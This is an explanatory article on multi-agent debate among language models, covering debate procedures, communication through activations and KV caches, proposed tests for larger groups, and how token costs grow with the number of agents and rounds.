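# Debate and communication among more than two AI models: coordination and cost

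## How do AI models debate, and what can they send each other besides text?

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting better answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question. Each then reads the others' answers and responds again. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. The models need no further training. The hope is that comparing different lines of reasoning will expose errors. In more recent research, the models send one another some of the numbers they compute internally instead of text.

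An *agent* is one running instance of a language model with its own prompt and its own context (the text it works from). Three agents can be copies of one model and still give different answers, because a model normally picks its words with some randomness. A *round* is one step in which every agent writes or revises its answer once. The *topology* is the pattern of who reads whom. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) treats it as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output reaches another. A debate is all-to-all when every agent reads every other, so three agents need six arrows. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that researchers had settled on all-to-all groups, verbatim exchange of text and a closing vote, largely by convention and with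 little comparison of alternatives.

### All-to-all debate, step by step

The pattern comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024), which first circulated in May 2023.

1. Every agent gets the question and answers it alone, with its reasoning. This is round one.
2. A program pastes the full answers of all the other agents into each agent's context, with a request to treat them as advice and give an updated answer.
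3. Every agent writes a new answer, which completes round two. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for as many rounds as the researchers choose.
4. If the agents still disagree at the end, the commonest answer wins.

One of the paper's examples is the sum 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18, which equals 3 + 63 + 19 − 378 = −293. In round one, three agents answered 378 (the last product alone), −351 and −357. All three were wrong, so a vote at that point could not have picked the right answer. Each agent then read the other two answers and tried again. In round two they answered −293, −293 and 19, and the right answer won the vote two to one.

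That example shows the method at its best, but the same paper includes debates that ended in a wrong answer. In one, two agents had to work out the true size of a concert audience, given that a report of 48 people was 20% too high. One agent solved 1.2x = 48 and got the correct answer, 40. The other subtracted 20% from 48 and rounded the result, 38.4, to 38. After reading the second agent's solution, the first agent changed its answer from 40 to 38.

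Du and colleagues tested a variant in which each agent saw only the others' final answers. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.5% on sums like the one above, and from 71.1% to 63.0% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Reading the other agents' arguments therefore seems to help more than just seeing how many agents chose each answer. The agents don't have to agree, but they did in about 89% of the arithmetic debates. The researchers found the models rather too "agreeable". A prompt that gave more weight to the other agents' opinions produced quicker agreement and worse final answers.

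Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which AI agents argue in front of a human who then decides. Du and colleagues contrast their own method with this one. The 2018 proposal is meant to help a judge who may know less than the debaters, and its measure of success is how often the judge is right. All-to-all debate instead produces the debaters' own revised answers, and agreement among them is welcome. Motger and colleagues point out that some definitions of debate expect a common answer, some do not require consensus, and some put a judge in charge. Their own criteria require at least two agents that discuss the same task and can oppose each other over several rounds, which excludes a single agent criticising itself and a chain of agents that each do a separate part of a job.

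### The two baselines

A debate runs a model many times, so some of its gain may come just from the extra computation. Researchers therefore compare debate with a single agent that answers once and with a majority vote among agents that never communicate. The vote relies on correct answers matching each other more often than wrong ones do.

Du and colleagues compared three agents debating for two rounds with six agents voting, so that both methods produced six answers per question. All the agents were copies of an early-2023 version of GPT-3.5. On a hundred random sums, a single agent got 67.0% right, the vote 75.0% and the debate 81.8%. On a hundred grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, a single agent got 77.0%, the vote 81.0% and the debate 85.0%. Most of these figures are uncertain by about four points either way, so neither gap between vote and debate is strong evidence alone.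 The debate also beat the vote on two further GSM8K samples, by five and eight points, which is better evidence.

If six agents were each right 67% of the time and their errors were independent, at least three would be right on about 90% of the sums, which is nearly always enough to win the vote when the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting raised accuracy only modestly, to 75.0%, which suggests that copies of one model tend to fail on the same sums.

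A comparison has a *matched budget* when both sides use the same number of tokens or the same compute. (A token is a piece of text, roughly a short word or part of a longer one.) Here the two sides are closely matched in how much they write. On arithmetic, the voters generated 564 tokens per question on average and the debaters 548. Those counts leave out what the agents read, and in round two a debater has to process the other agents' answers, while a voter does not.

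### What happens inside a model when it reads and writes

Understanding what else agents could exchange requires a rough picture of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. The model uses a table to convert each input token into an *embedding*, a list of some thousands of numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer replaces every token's list with a new one of the same length. A token's list, or vector, at a given layer is called an *activation*. Terms vary. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods for passing internal states between models, calls this vector a "hidden state" and uses "activation" for any intermediate result. The model uses the last layer's vector for the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities.

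Within each layer, *attention* is the step that lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token t with the keys of token t and all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

output(t) = w(t,1) · value(1) + w(t,2) · value(2) + … + w(t,t) · value(t)

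The weight w(t,s) is larger the better the query of token t matches the key of token s. In the sum above, the activation for "18" can in this way take in the "21" and the multiplication sign that precede it. (Real models run many such comparisons side by side in each layer, as separate attention heads.)

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text never changes them. The model can compute them once and keep them. The stored keys and values for every token at every layer are called the *KV cache*.

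With the cache, the model works in two phases. In *prefill* it processes its whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache and produces the first new token. In *decode* it writes the rest one token at a time, computing only the new token's vectors and reading the earlier tokens' vectors from the cache. Suppose an agent in round two of a debate has a 500-token prompt containing the question, its own first answer and two other agents' answers. It prefills those 500 tokens together and then decodes its reply.

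Sending text duplicates some computation. Agent 1 decodes its answer token by token, and agents 2 and 3 then each prefill the same tokens to build their own activations. Liu also argues that an activation can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, about 15 to 17 in practice, whereas an activation of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each occupies 131,072 bits. These figures are correct for storage but are a poor measure of useful content, because messages run to many tokens and much of an activation may be of no use to the receiver. Liu acknowledges this and notes that a larger message can even harm the receiver's performance if its layers or positions do not line up with the receiver's.

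### What one model can send another

The *sender* is the model that shares its text or internal state, and the *receiver* is the model that uses it. Usually the sender shares text, which is added to the receiver's prompt.

The next step up is a sequence of averaged token embeddings. CIPHER, the oldest method in Liu's list and now mostly of historical interest, uses this approach. At each step, the sender passes on the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single token. If the sender in the concert problem gives a probability of 0.6 to "40" and 0.4 to "38", the receiver gets 0.6 times the embedding of "40" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "38". This preserves information about how close the choice was, which a written "40" would lose.

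A sender can also pass activations from one of its layers. A program copies a vector, such as the one for the last token of the sender's text. While the receiver processes its own prompt, the program adds that vector to one of the receiver's activations or replaces the activation with it. Attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into the vector, so it reflects the sender's whole context to some degree. But the receiver gets only that one vector, so it cannot attend to the sender's earlier tokens individually.

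Sending a whole KV cache removes that restriction. The receiver loads the sender's keys and values in front of its own and continues as if it had processed the sender's text itself. If the receiver needs only what the sender has read, the sender can stop after prefill without writing anything. Liu regards this as the main source of speed in such methods. The drawback is the cache's size, which grows with the number of tokens and the number of layers.

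| What travels | What the sender must expose | What the receiver must accept | How alike the models must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Its written output | An ordinary prompt | No requirement |
| Averaged token embeddings | Its probabilities for the next token | Vectors in place of input tokens | A common embedding table |
| Activations at one layer | The vectors at that layer | Changes to its own activations in mid-computation | The same model, or a translator between the two |
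| Whole KV cache | Keys and values at every layer | A cache that it did not compute, with positions in order | The same model, or a translator; without one, layer counts and vector sizes must match |

The first row is the only one that works with models whose makers keep the internals private. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, using only ordinary access to both. On twenty GSM8K problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone 14, and the pair 17. Twenty problems are too few to tell us much about accuracy. An outsider could not have made the two systems exchange activations, because that requires running the models oneself. In academic work, that means using open-weight models, whose makers publish the parameters.

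Compatibility is the harder requirement. Two copies of the same model represent things identically, so one can use the other's activations unchanged. Two versions of a model that received different further training have similar but not identical representations. Models from different families may even use vectors of different sizes. For example, a cache from a Llama model with vectors 4,096 numbers long does not fit a Qwen model that expects 5,120. Equal sizes do not guarantee compatibility either, because two models can store different features in vectors of the same shape. A *translator*, a learned map from one model's activations into a form that another can use, can overcome these differences. Twelve of the eighteen works that Liu compares avoid the problem by assuming that the sender and receiver are the same model.

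People also can't read activations or caches without tools to interpret them, a disadvantage that accuracy figures don't measure. With text, anyone can read the concert debate afterwards and find where the agent with the right answer gave it up.

Text is also easier to combine when an agent receives messages from more than one sender. The second answer can follow the first in the prompt, but two KV caches each have an entry for position one, so the receiver needs some rule for combining them.

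## What does an experiment with two models leave untested?

Much of the work on activation-level communication, in which models pass each other activations or KV caches instead of text, starts with one sender and one receiver. This makes it easy to overlook that a receiver with several senders needs a rule for combining their internal states. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (Ramesh and Li, 2025) presents one of the simplest activation-level methods and tests it only on pairs of models, so it is a good case for asking what would carry over to a larger group.

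### Two models and one vector

Ramesh and Li call the sender A and the receiver B. Each has its own prompt.

1. B processes its prompt and pauses after layer j.
2. A processes its prompt as far as layer k and stops there, without writing anything.
3. A program takes the activation of A's last token, a, and the activation of B's last token, b. It puts a new vector f(a, b) in the place of b.
4. B runs its remaining layers and writes its answer as usual.

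Ramesh and Li tried three versions of f: the sum a + b, the mean ½(a + b), and replacement, which discards b and uses a. The exchange happens only once, because they argue that one vector from a late enough layer already carries what A has computed about its whole prompt.

Neither model needs any training. For models whose representations differ a lot, the paper adds a translator, a matrix W that multiplies a before step 3. Ramesh and Li fitted W on 3,072 sentences of ordinary web text by giving both models the same sentence and minimising the squared distance between Wa and B's own activation. When Llama-3.2-3B sends its activation to Llama-3.1-8B, W turns 3,072 numbers into 4,096. Without W, replacement overwrites only the last 3,072 of B's 4,096 numbers.

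The experiment tested every combination of k and j from 1 to 30 on two small games to choose the layers, and settled on k = j = 26 with replacement. The scores on those games are therefore slightly inflated, though the later benchmarks do not have this problem.

### What the results show

In the game Countries, A reads a sentence such as "Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens" and B has to name the country she is in. In Tip Sheets, A reads news about three companies and B has to pick the one to invest in. Without A, B cannot determine the country and can only guess at the company.

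With two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, model B answered 0% of the Countries questions correctly when model A sent nothing, 69% when A sent a text message, and 78% when A's vector replaced B's own. Adding or averaging the two vectors gave only 34% and 36%. A single model with both prompts in its context got 84%, which is a natural ceiling. On Tip Sheets, the scores were 38.6% with no message, 74.3% with text, 90.0% with replacement, and 100% for the single model. The 8B model gave the same ordering, but the gaps between text and replacement were smaller. On Countries, it scored 77% with text and 83% with replacement.

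The paper reports confidence intervals less than a point wide for these scores. They can't describe the uncertainty about new prompts, because with 100 prompts and a score of 78% the standard error is about four points. The jump from 0% to 78% is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 77% and 83% could be.

In the reasoning benchmarks, both models get the same question. A is the 3B model and B is the 8B model. Each task has 100 randomly chosen questions. The comparison method is the text debate of Du and colleagues, reduced to two agents and two rounds, with a third round added in an appendix. Scores are percentages. For Biographies, where the models write short biographies of computer scientists, a fact-checking model produces the scores.

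| Task | 8B model alone | Text debate, two rounds | Text debate, three rounds | Activation, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 83.9 | 80.2 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| GSM8K | 60 | 75 | 79 | 64 |
| High-school psychology | 65 | 83 | 70 | 85 |
| Formal logic | 42 | 37 | 45 | 47 |
| College biology | 50 | 71 | 63 | 78 |
| Professional law | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Public relations | 53 | 63 | 74 | 74 |

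The abstract's "up to 27.0% improvement" is a relative gain on formal logic, where the score rose from 37 to 47, or ten more correct answers out of a hundred. Compared with two-round debate, communicating activations scores higher on five tasks, ties on law, and scores 11 points lower on GSM8K. Compared with three-round debate, it scores higher on four tasks, ties on one, and scores lower on two.

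The last five tasks are subjects from MMLU, and the paper also ran all 57. Its main text says activations outperform debate on 48 of them, but the full table has 35 wins, 13 ties and 9 losses. Activations average 62.7 ± 2.2 and debate 60.7 ± 2.0, a gap no larger than the margins of error. Five of the nine losses were in mathematics, statistics, physics and chemistry, by 13 to 22 points. Together with the GSM8K result, these losses suggest that one vector is a poor substitute for written reasoning when a question needs calculation, although activations did slightly better in a few quantitative subjects.

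The version of W fitted on web text helped on four tasks and hurt on three, with the high-school psychology score falling from 85% to 70%. A version fitted on GSM8K training questions raised the GSM8K score from 64% to 78%, about level with debate, but this requires data from the task.

The claim of using less than a quarter of the compute also depends on how the text baseline is run. The paper's formula assumes that both methods reprocess the whole prompt for every token a model writes, which a KV cache avoids. Either way, A saves the compute needed to write a message.

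### What one sender and one receiver leave out

An experiment with two models doesn't test how a receiver should choose among senders, because there is only one. The paper's figures suggest that the choice would matter. On Biographies, Gemma-2-2B scored 83.0% alone, 84.0% with a vector from Llama-3.2-3B and 73.0% with one from Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Ramesh and Li found larger gains where the two models' activations were more alike, so similarity might serve as a criterion for choosing a sender, but they had only six pairs. The number of possible topologies also grows quickly. With n agents there are n(n − 1) possible one-way links, each present or absent, which gives 4 topologies for two agents, 64 for three and about a million for five.

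Two agents that disagree can't form a majority, and the paper describes no rule for ties, which may have affected the baseline. In a one-round debate the agents only answer alone, so if ties went to a coin toss, the expected GSM8K score would be 59%, the average of the two models' own scores of 58% and 60%. The paper reports 72%. Sampling error doesn't easily explain such a gap, so either the tie rule favoured correct answers or the paper defines a round differently. Three or more agents can form a majority, but they also add the risk that a lone correct agent gives way to several wrong ones.

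An experiment with two models doesn't test how to merge messages from several senders or whether their order matters, because each model receives messages from only one other. Replacement, for example, can't merge messages because it has room for only one sender's vector. In *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, Baquero and Brito (2026) joined the KV caches of two senders end to end for a third agent to read. Reversing the order changed accuracy by six points when the senders had seen the question and by eight when they hadn't, and the better order was different in the two cases.

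An experiment with two models also doesn't test relays, where a message passes through at least one middle agent. In Countries, replacement delivered 78 of a possible 84 correct answers, about 93%. As an illustration, if a chain lost the same share at every step and the losses were independent, about 80% would survive three steps. An experiment with one step can't show whether losses add up like this or whether a middle agent might repair a message.

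With only two models, the source of an error is easy to find. If B does worse with A's vector than alone, the vector is the cause. With four senders, the receiver might get any of sixteen combinations of messages, including no messages. Two messages that are harmless separately may mislead the receiver together, so removing senders one at a time won't always find the source of an error.

The two-model games still show that a single vector can carry a fact that the receiver needs and does not have. They also show that, for one message between copies of a model, replacing the receiver's activation with the sender's works better than summing or averaging the two. The benchmarks show that a vector from a smaller model can improve a larger one on some tasks, sometimes across model families and without a translator. It is also reasonable to conclude that one vector can sometimes replace one text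 message with less compute. The evidence does not establish the broader claim that activations are a better medium for "multi-agent" communication.

### Group sizes in recent work

Later papers have tested more than two agents. Of these, *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ordinary all-to-all debate. Each agent's message consists of six vectors followed by a short text answer. The model produces the vectors by feeding its last-layer activation back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Each agent reads the vectors and text of all the others.

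Mou and colleagues trained a very small model, a 1B Llama, first to write such messages alone, then to read them in two-agent, two-round dialogues. Their main tests used three agents and two rounds, on 300 questions from each of eight datasets. Majority-vote accuracy averaged 58.1% with 72 tokens per question, compared with 59.4% and 505 tokens for the same model trained to exchange only text.

In the HyLaT experiments, accuracy began to fall with more than three agents. The text-trained version showed the same pattern, so the vectors can't be the whole explanation. Retraining HyLaT on 3,400 four-agent dialogues reduced the drop in accuracy, which suggests that the drop came partly from training the model in pairs and then testing it in larger groups.

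A separate experiment paired one Llama-3.2-1B agent with one Qwen2-1.5B agent for two rounds, giving each a small network to translate the other's vectors. The mixed pair worked, though it did not always beat two copies of the stronger model. HyLaT has therefore been tested with more than two agents and with different models, but not with different models in a group of more than two.

Other papers use four agents in a fixed chain. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns them the roles of planner, critic, refiner and judge. Each agent passes its internal states to the next model through the part of the input that normally receives images. Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 6.0 points higher than when the same chain exchanged text, and it was higher in five of the six teams. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*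 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar chain with copies of one model and passes on the KV cache of a single layer.

These chains do test how one receiver handles several messages, because each agent gets what all the earlier ones produced. They don't test disagreement, because the roles and order are fixed and only the last agent gives an answer, so there is no vote and no dissenter. The main experiments also keep the group at four agents, so they can't show how accuracy changes with group size.

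Parallel arrangements, where several agents work separately and one reads the results, have mostly had two senders. Baquero and Brito used two senders in this arrangement for their main accuracy tests. They also proposed a fixed rule for ordering caches and checked it for two to five senders on synthetic tensors, which are arrays of made-up numbers in the shape of a cache. The merged cache was identical whatever order the senders arrived in. This check used no questions or answers, so it didn't measure accuracy with five senders. For more than two senders, they report that merging "transports and colocates latent traces but does not by itself compose them", meaning that the receiver has all the pieces but doesn't put them together.

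They also describe an earlier system, Agent Primitives, which merges the caches of three agents. Each agent attempts the whole task, so the receiver only has to choose among complete attempts. Huang, Mallavarapu and Kalt (2026), in *Beyond Evidence Coverage*, simulate two workers inside one model by blocking attention between two halves of its input, and they say that larger numbers of workers remain untested.

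| Work | Arrangement | Agents in accuracy tests | Models | Checked only on synthetic tensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and Li | One sender, one receiver | 2 | Same or different | – |
| Mou and colleagues, main tests | All-to-all, two rounds | 3, with further tests that vary the number | Copies of one model | – |
| Mou and colleagues, mixed test | Two agents reading each other, two rounds | 2 | Different | – |
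| Baquero and Brito | Parallel senders, one receiver | 2 senders and 1 receiver in the main tests | Copies of one model | 2 to 5 senders, order of merging |
| Agent Primitives, as Baquero and Brito describe it | Parallel solvers, one selector | 3 solvers | Not stated | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Two blocks of evidence, one answer | 2 simulated workers | One model | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed chain of four roles | 4 | Two or four different models | – |
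| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed chain of four roles | 4 | Copies of one model | – |

### Conventions that only work with familiar partners

The fall in HyLaT's accuracy outside its training conditions resembles a problem already known from research on agents that learn to cooperate. *Other-Play* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players who can't talk each choose one of ten levers and get a payoff only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two players who train together soon agree on one of the nine and earn 1.0 every time. But their choice among the nine is arbitrary, so players from different training runs match only about one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. With a stranger, the better choice is the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

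*Other-Play* randomly relabels equivalent options during training so that arbitrary agreements no longer help the agents. Agents also depended on such agreements in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other limited hints. They did well with the partner they had trained with and much worse with partners from other training runs.

In *Emergent Communication at Scale*, Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022) had agents invent their own codes to describe images, and found that larger populations did not by themselves produce codes that generalised better. A larger population might have been expected to help, because a private code is less useful when partners keep changing. The researchers then looked for other ways to benefit from a population, such as voting and having agents imitate one another.

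Large language models already share a language, so a new model can join a text debate without retraining any of the models. Ramesh and Li note that inventing a meaningful language from scratch had remained difficult, and that text between pretrained models became the promising alternative.

Agents that communicate through trained vectors still need to learn to read each other's vectors. When Mou and colleagues skipped that training stage for HyLaT, 22% of outputs were malformed and majority-vote accuracy dropped from 58.1% to 44.0%. Even the complete HyLaT model has been tested mostly with copies of itself. HyLaT agents can fall back on text, though, and they worked in groups with agents that communicate only in text.

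Ramesh and Li's basic method doesn't train the models together, so they can't develop a private convention. Its difficulty with unfamiliar models would instead come from mismatched representations, as in the Gemma example.

### A test that would show generalisation

The task should give each agent something the others lack, so that extra computation alone can't explain an improvement. Baquero and Brito's benchmark does this for two senders. One agent reads "Alice is 3× as old as Bob", another reads "Together they are 40", and the answer, Alice's age, is 30. Over 100 such problems, an agent with one half got 5% or 2% right, depending on the half, and an agent with both halves got 100%.

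The result from Huang and colleagues points the same way. In one of their follow-up tests, letting the second worker attend to the first one's text improved the score by 5.4 points when each held one of the two necessary paragraphs. When one worker held both, the change was −0.8, which is indistinguishable from zero. (The score is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.)

The test would then need several group sizes, such as two, three, five and nine agents. Splitting the problem into more pieces also makes it harder, so one version of the test should increase the number of necessary pieces, while another keeps it at two and gives the remaining agents irrelevant text. If accuracy falls only in the first version, the receiver has trouble combining facts. If it falls in the second, the extra messages themselves reduce accuracy.

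A useful measure is the share of the possible gain that the group recovers:

share = (group − best agent alone) ÷ (one agent with everything − best agent alone)

On Countries with the 3B model, taking the silent receiver's score as the "alone" figure, the share is (78 − 0) ÷ (84 − 0) = 93% for replacement and 82% for text. On Tip Sheets the shares are 84% and 58%. A method generalises in size if its share does not fall much as agents are added, including at group sizes not used in training. Results after retraining for a larger group, like HyLaT's four-agent version, are useful but measure something different, so they belong in a separate column.

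An experiment should compare groups of each size with a single agent, a majority vote and a text debate that all use the same resources. Total compute, or running time on the same hardware, is a fairer measure of those resources than tokens, because a token count would miss nearly all the work of an agent that computes with vectors and writes no text. The experimenters should also choose the number of debate rounds on separate questions, because it can change the result. In Ramesh and Li's GSM8K test, adding a third round raised the debate's score by four points.

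To test how models work with unfamiliar partners, researchers can repeat any training several times with different random seeds and then pair models from different runs. Four training runs of a sender and a receiver give four familiar pairings and twelve unfamiliar ones. In larger groups, one condition could add a newcomer to agents that trained together, and another could use only agents that had never trained together. Methods without training could be tested on models from different developers instead. In every condition, researchers could swap in a message from another question to check that the receiver is using the messages.

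Testing all this takes many more questions than the 100 per task in Ramesh and Li's benchmarks. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly 1,200 questions per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference around an accuracy of 75%. Using the same questions in every condition lowers that number by an amount that depends on how often the methods fail on the same questions.

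## How fast does the cost of a debate grow with each added debater?

Each agent added to an all-to-all debate writes one more answer per round, which every agent then has to read. The total text written therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the total text read grows with the square of that number. The difference is barely visible in tests with two agents because there are so few answers to read.

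### One round and a whole debate

Suppose n agents debate a question of p tokens, and every answer is m tokens long. From round two on, an agent's prompt contains the question and the latest answers of all n agents, including its own, which makes p + nm tokens. Per round, the group writes nm tokens and reads

n(p + nm) = np + n²m

With a question of p = 200 tokens and answers of m = 500 tokens, two agents read 2,400 tokens per round and write 1,000, ten read 52,000 and write 5,000, and fifty read 1,260,000 and write 25,000. Adding one agent to a group of n adds p + (2n + 1)m tokens of reading per round, because the new agent reads the question and n + 1 answers, and each of the others reads one more answer. The third agent therefore adds 2,700 tokens, the eleventh 10,700 and the fifty-first 50,700.

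Over R rounds, the debaters read Rnp + (R − 1)n²m tokens and write Rnm. If Rn separate agents take a majority vote instead, they write the same number of tokens but read only Rnp. With three debaters and two rounds, the debate uses 8,700 tokens in total and the vote uses 4,200, or 0.48 times as many. With ten debaters and two rounds, the debate uses 64,000 and the vote uses 14,000.

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) give the same formula in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*. Using four open-weight models, they compared three agents debating for two rounds with six agents voting. The formula predicts that the vote uses 0.48 times as many tokens as the debate, and in most cases the measured ratio was between 0.43 and 0.53. There were exceptions, including one where the two methods used almost the same number of tokens.

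The formula assumes that agents share everything they write. Many current models write a long private chain of reasoning before answering, which the user pays for but the other agents don't need to read. If each agent writes 5,000 tokens and shares only 500, the group reads more than it writes only when there are ten or more agents. A test with just a few such agents can therefore make reading look almost free.

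### Keeping the full history

Some debates keep every earlier answer in the prompt instead of only the latest ones. In round r, each agent then reads (r − 1)nm tokens of answers, and the total reading over R rounds becomes

Rnp + n²m · R(R − 1)/2

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate*, derive that the number of tokens agents read also grows with the square of the number of rounds when each agent sees the full history. Ten agents debating for five rounds read 510,000 tokens if they see the full history and 210,000 if they see only the latest answers.

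### Four kinds of cost

With two agents, the cost, waiting time, prompt length and memory use are all modest, so it matters little which one a paper reports. They grow at different rates as agents are added. The table shows one revision round with the same 200-token question and 500-token answers.

| Cost | Formula | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read, billed as input | n(p + nm) | 2,400 | 52,000 | 1,260,000 |
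| Tokens written, billed as output | nm | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Context that one agent needs | p + nm + m | 1,700 | 5,700 | 25,700 |
| Tokens in the server's KV caches, all agents at once | n(p + nm + m) | 3,400 | 57,000 | 1,285,000 |
| Chance that at least one agent is slow, if 1 answer in 20 is | 1 − 0.95ⁿ | 10% | 40% | 92% |

*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives prices from cents to tens of dollars per million tokens, depending on the model and provider. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. At an illustrative $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the round in the table costs 0.7 cents with two agents, 7.7 cents with ten and $1.39 with fifty. With five or more agents, input tokens account for most of the cost.

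Waiting time grows more slowly. The agents can work in parallel within a round, but the next round can't start until the slowest has finished, so the total wait is the sum of each round's slowest time. This is rarely noticeable with two agents, but in a group of fifty, some agent is nearly always slow. If the machine can't run all the agents at once, some also have to queue.

Models take less time to read a token (prefill) than to write one (decoding). *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with nine independent answers across 23 small models on a workstation with two graphics cards. In debate, the models wrote 1.06 times as many tokens and processed 3.42 times as many in total, but took only 1.61 times as long. Counting only written tokens would make the two methods look nearly equal in compute.

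Server memory matters most to people who run the models themselves. Each agent needs a KV cache for its whole context, so fifty agents running at once need room for 1,285,000 tokens. Running them one after another uses less memory but takes longer.

### When the context window is the limit

A model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, usually has to hold both the prompt and the reply. Some commercial models have accepted a million tokens since 2024. Even a window of 128,000 tokens can hold the latest answers of 254 agents in the example, or the full history of 63 agents in round five. But 254 agents would together read about 32 million tokens per round, so cost is likely to become a problem well before the context window does.

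A debate's total input is larger than the context any one agent needs. Wu and colleagues measured 59,200 input tokens for three agents debating for five rounds with full histories, and describe this as more than typical context windows hold. But that figure is the sum of all fifteen prompts. By their formula, it implies answers of about 660 tokens, so the longest prompt, which contains twelve answers, has about 7,900 tokens. That could overflow an 8,000-token window once the agent starts writing, but not most windows in use in 2026.

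The window does matter if it is small or if the operator caps it to save money. Nguyen and colleagues studied this case with five open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each agent has W tokens for reading and writing together. After reading the question and the other agents' messages, and setting aside a small overhead c, it has

W − p − (n − 1)m − c

tokens left to write its answer. Their GSM8K problems average 128 tokens, and they allow 320 tokens per message and 64 for overhead. With a window of 2,000 tokens, an agent working alone has 1,808 tokens left, an agent in a group of four has 848, and one in a group of six has only 208. The median solution by one of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, takes 264 tokens, so more than half of its usual solutions no longer fit.

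Majority vote was more accurate than debate by 42 points with a context window of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point with 6,000. The 42-point lead is inflated because agents with no room left in the window still got 64 tokens to write, too few for a solution. Without those cases, the lead was 13.7 points.

Searching for the best group size by running debates at many window and group sizes used 49 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens as testing one agent. Nguyen and colleagues therefore predict a good group size from tests on one agent and a few independent answers per question.

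### What prompt caching saves

Prompt caching stores a prompt's KV cache so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it. Providers charge less for the reused tokens, and in 2025 several took 90% off the input price. Reuse works only up to the first token that differs, because each token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it.

In an ordinary debate, the agents' prompts stop matching early, so little of their text can be cached once and reused by all of them. Each prompt contains the question, then the agent's own answer, then the others' answers. With ten agents, each prompt is 5,200 tokens long, but only the first 200 tokens, which hold the question, are the same for all agents, and some providers don't cache beginnings that short. Giving each agent its own persona at the start of the prompt removes even that overlap. Agents based on different models can't share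 a cache.

Copies of one model can reuse nearly the whole prompt if it lists the answers in the same order for every agent and puts any agent-specific instructions at the end. With ten agents, if the first is charged full price and the other nine a tenth, a round costs as much as reading 9,880 tokens instead of 52,000. With fifty agents, it costs as much as reading 148,680 instead of 1,260,000. The cost still grows with the square of n, but much more slowly. One agent has to finish reading before the others start, or there is nothing to reuse. On a private server, sharing also saves memory, because the agents need only one copy of the common part.

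Caching can also narrow the cost gap between sending full histories and sending only the latest answers. With full histories, an agent's new prompt begins with its previous one, so only the newest answers are charged at full price. With only the latest answers, new answers replace the old ones in each prompt, so the agent can reuse little more than the question. In the example with ten agents and five rounds, a 90% discount reduces the cost of reading full histories from 510,000 tokens to the equivalent of about 233,000. Reading only the latest answers costs 210,000 tokens without any discount. These figures ignore the fee that some providers charge for storing a cache. Methods such as KVCOMM try to reuse cached answers even when the text before them differs.

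### Measured token counts

| Work | Agents and rounds | What each agent reads | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoa and colleagues, competition mathematics | 1 agent, 1 round | The question | 700 |
| Yoa and colleagues, same problems | 7 agents voting | The question | 5,200 |
| Yoa and colleagues, same problems | 3 agents, 2 rounds | Other agents' answers | 11,800 |
| Wu and colleagues, GSM8K | 3 agents, 5 rounds | Full history | 59,200 (input only) |
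| Wang and colleagues, average of five benchmarks | 8 agents, 3 rounds | Two other agents' latest answers | 12,400 |
| Wang and colleagues, same benchmarks | 8 agents, 14 rounds | Two other agents' latest answers | 57,400 |

The counts in the first three rows come from *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its debate cost about 17 times as much as a single answer. By the formula, three agents debating for two rounds cost at most 15 times as much, because the group writes six answers and reads nine. Either the agents wrote longer answers when debating, or the two rounds followed an initial one.

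Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, varied the number of rounds with GPT-4o-mini. Early and late rounds each used about 4,100 tokens, because an agent read only two of the latest answers each time. Accuracy was 77.3% after three rounds and 76.9% after fourteen. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, stopping at round three reduced token use on GSM8K from 26,800 to 6,400 with no loss of accuracy. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) reports that token use rises almost linearly with the number of rounds when each round's prompt stays about the same size.

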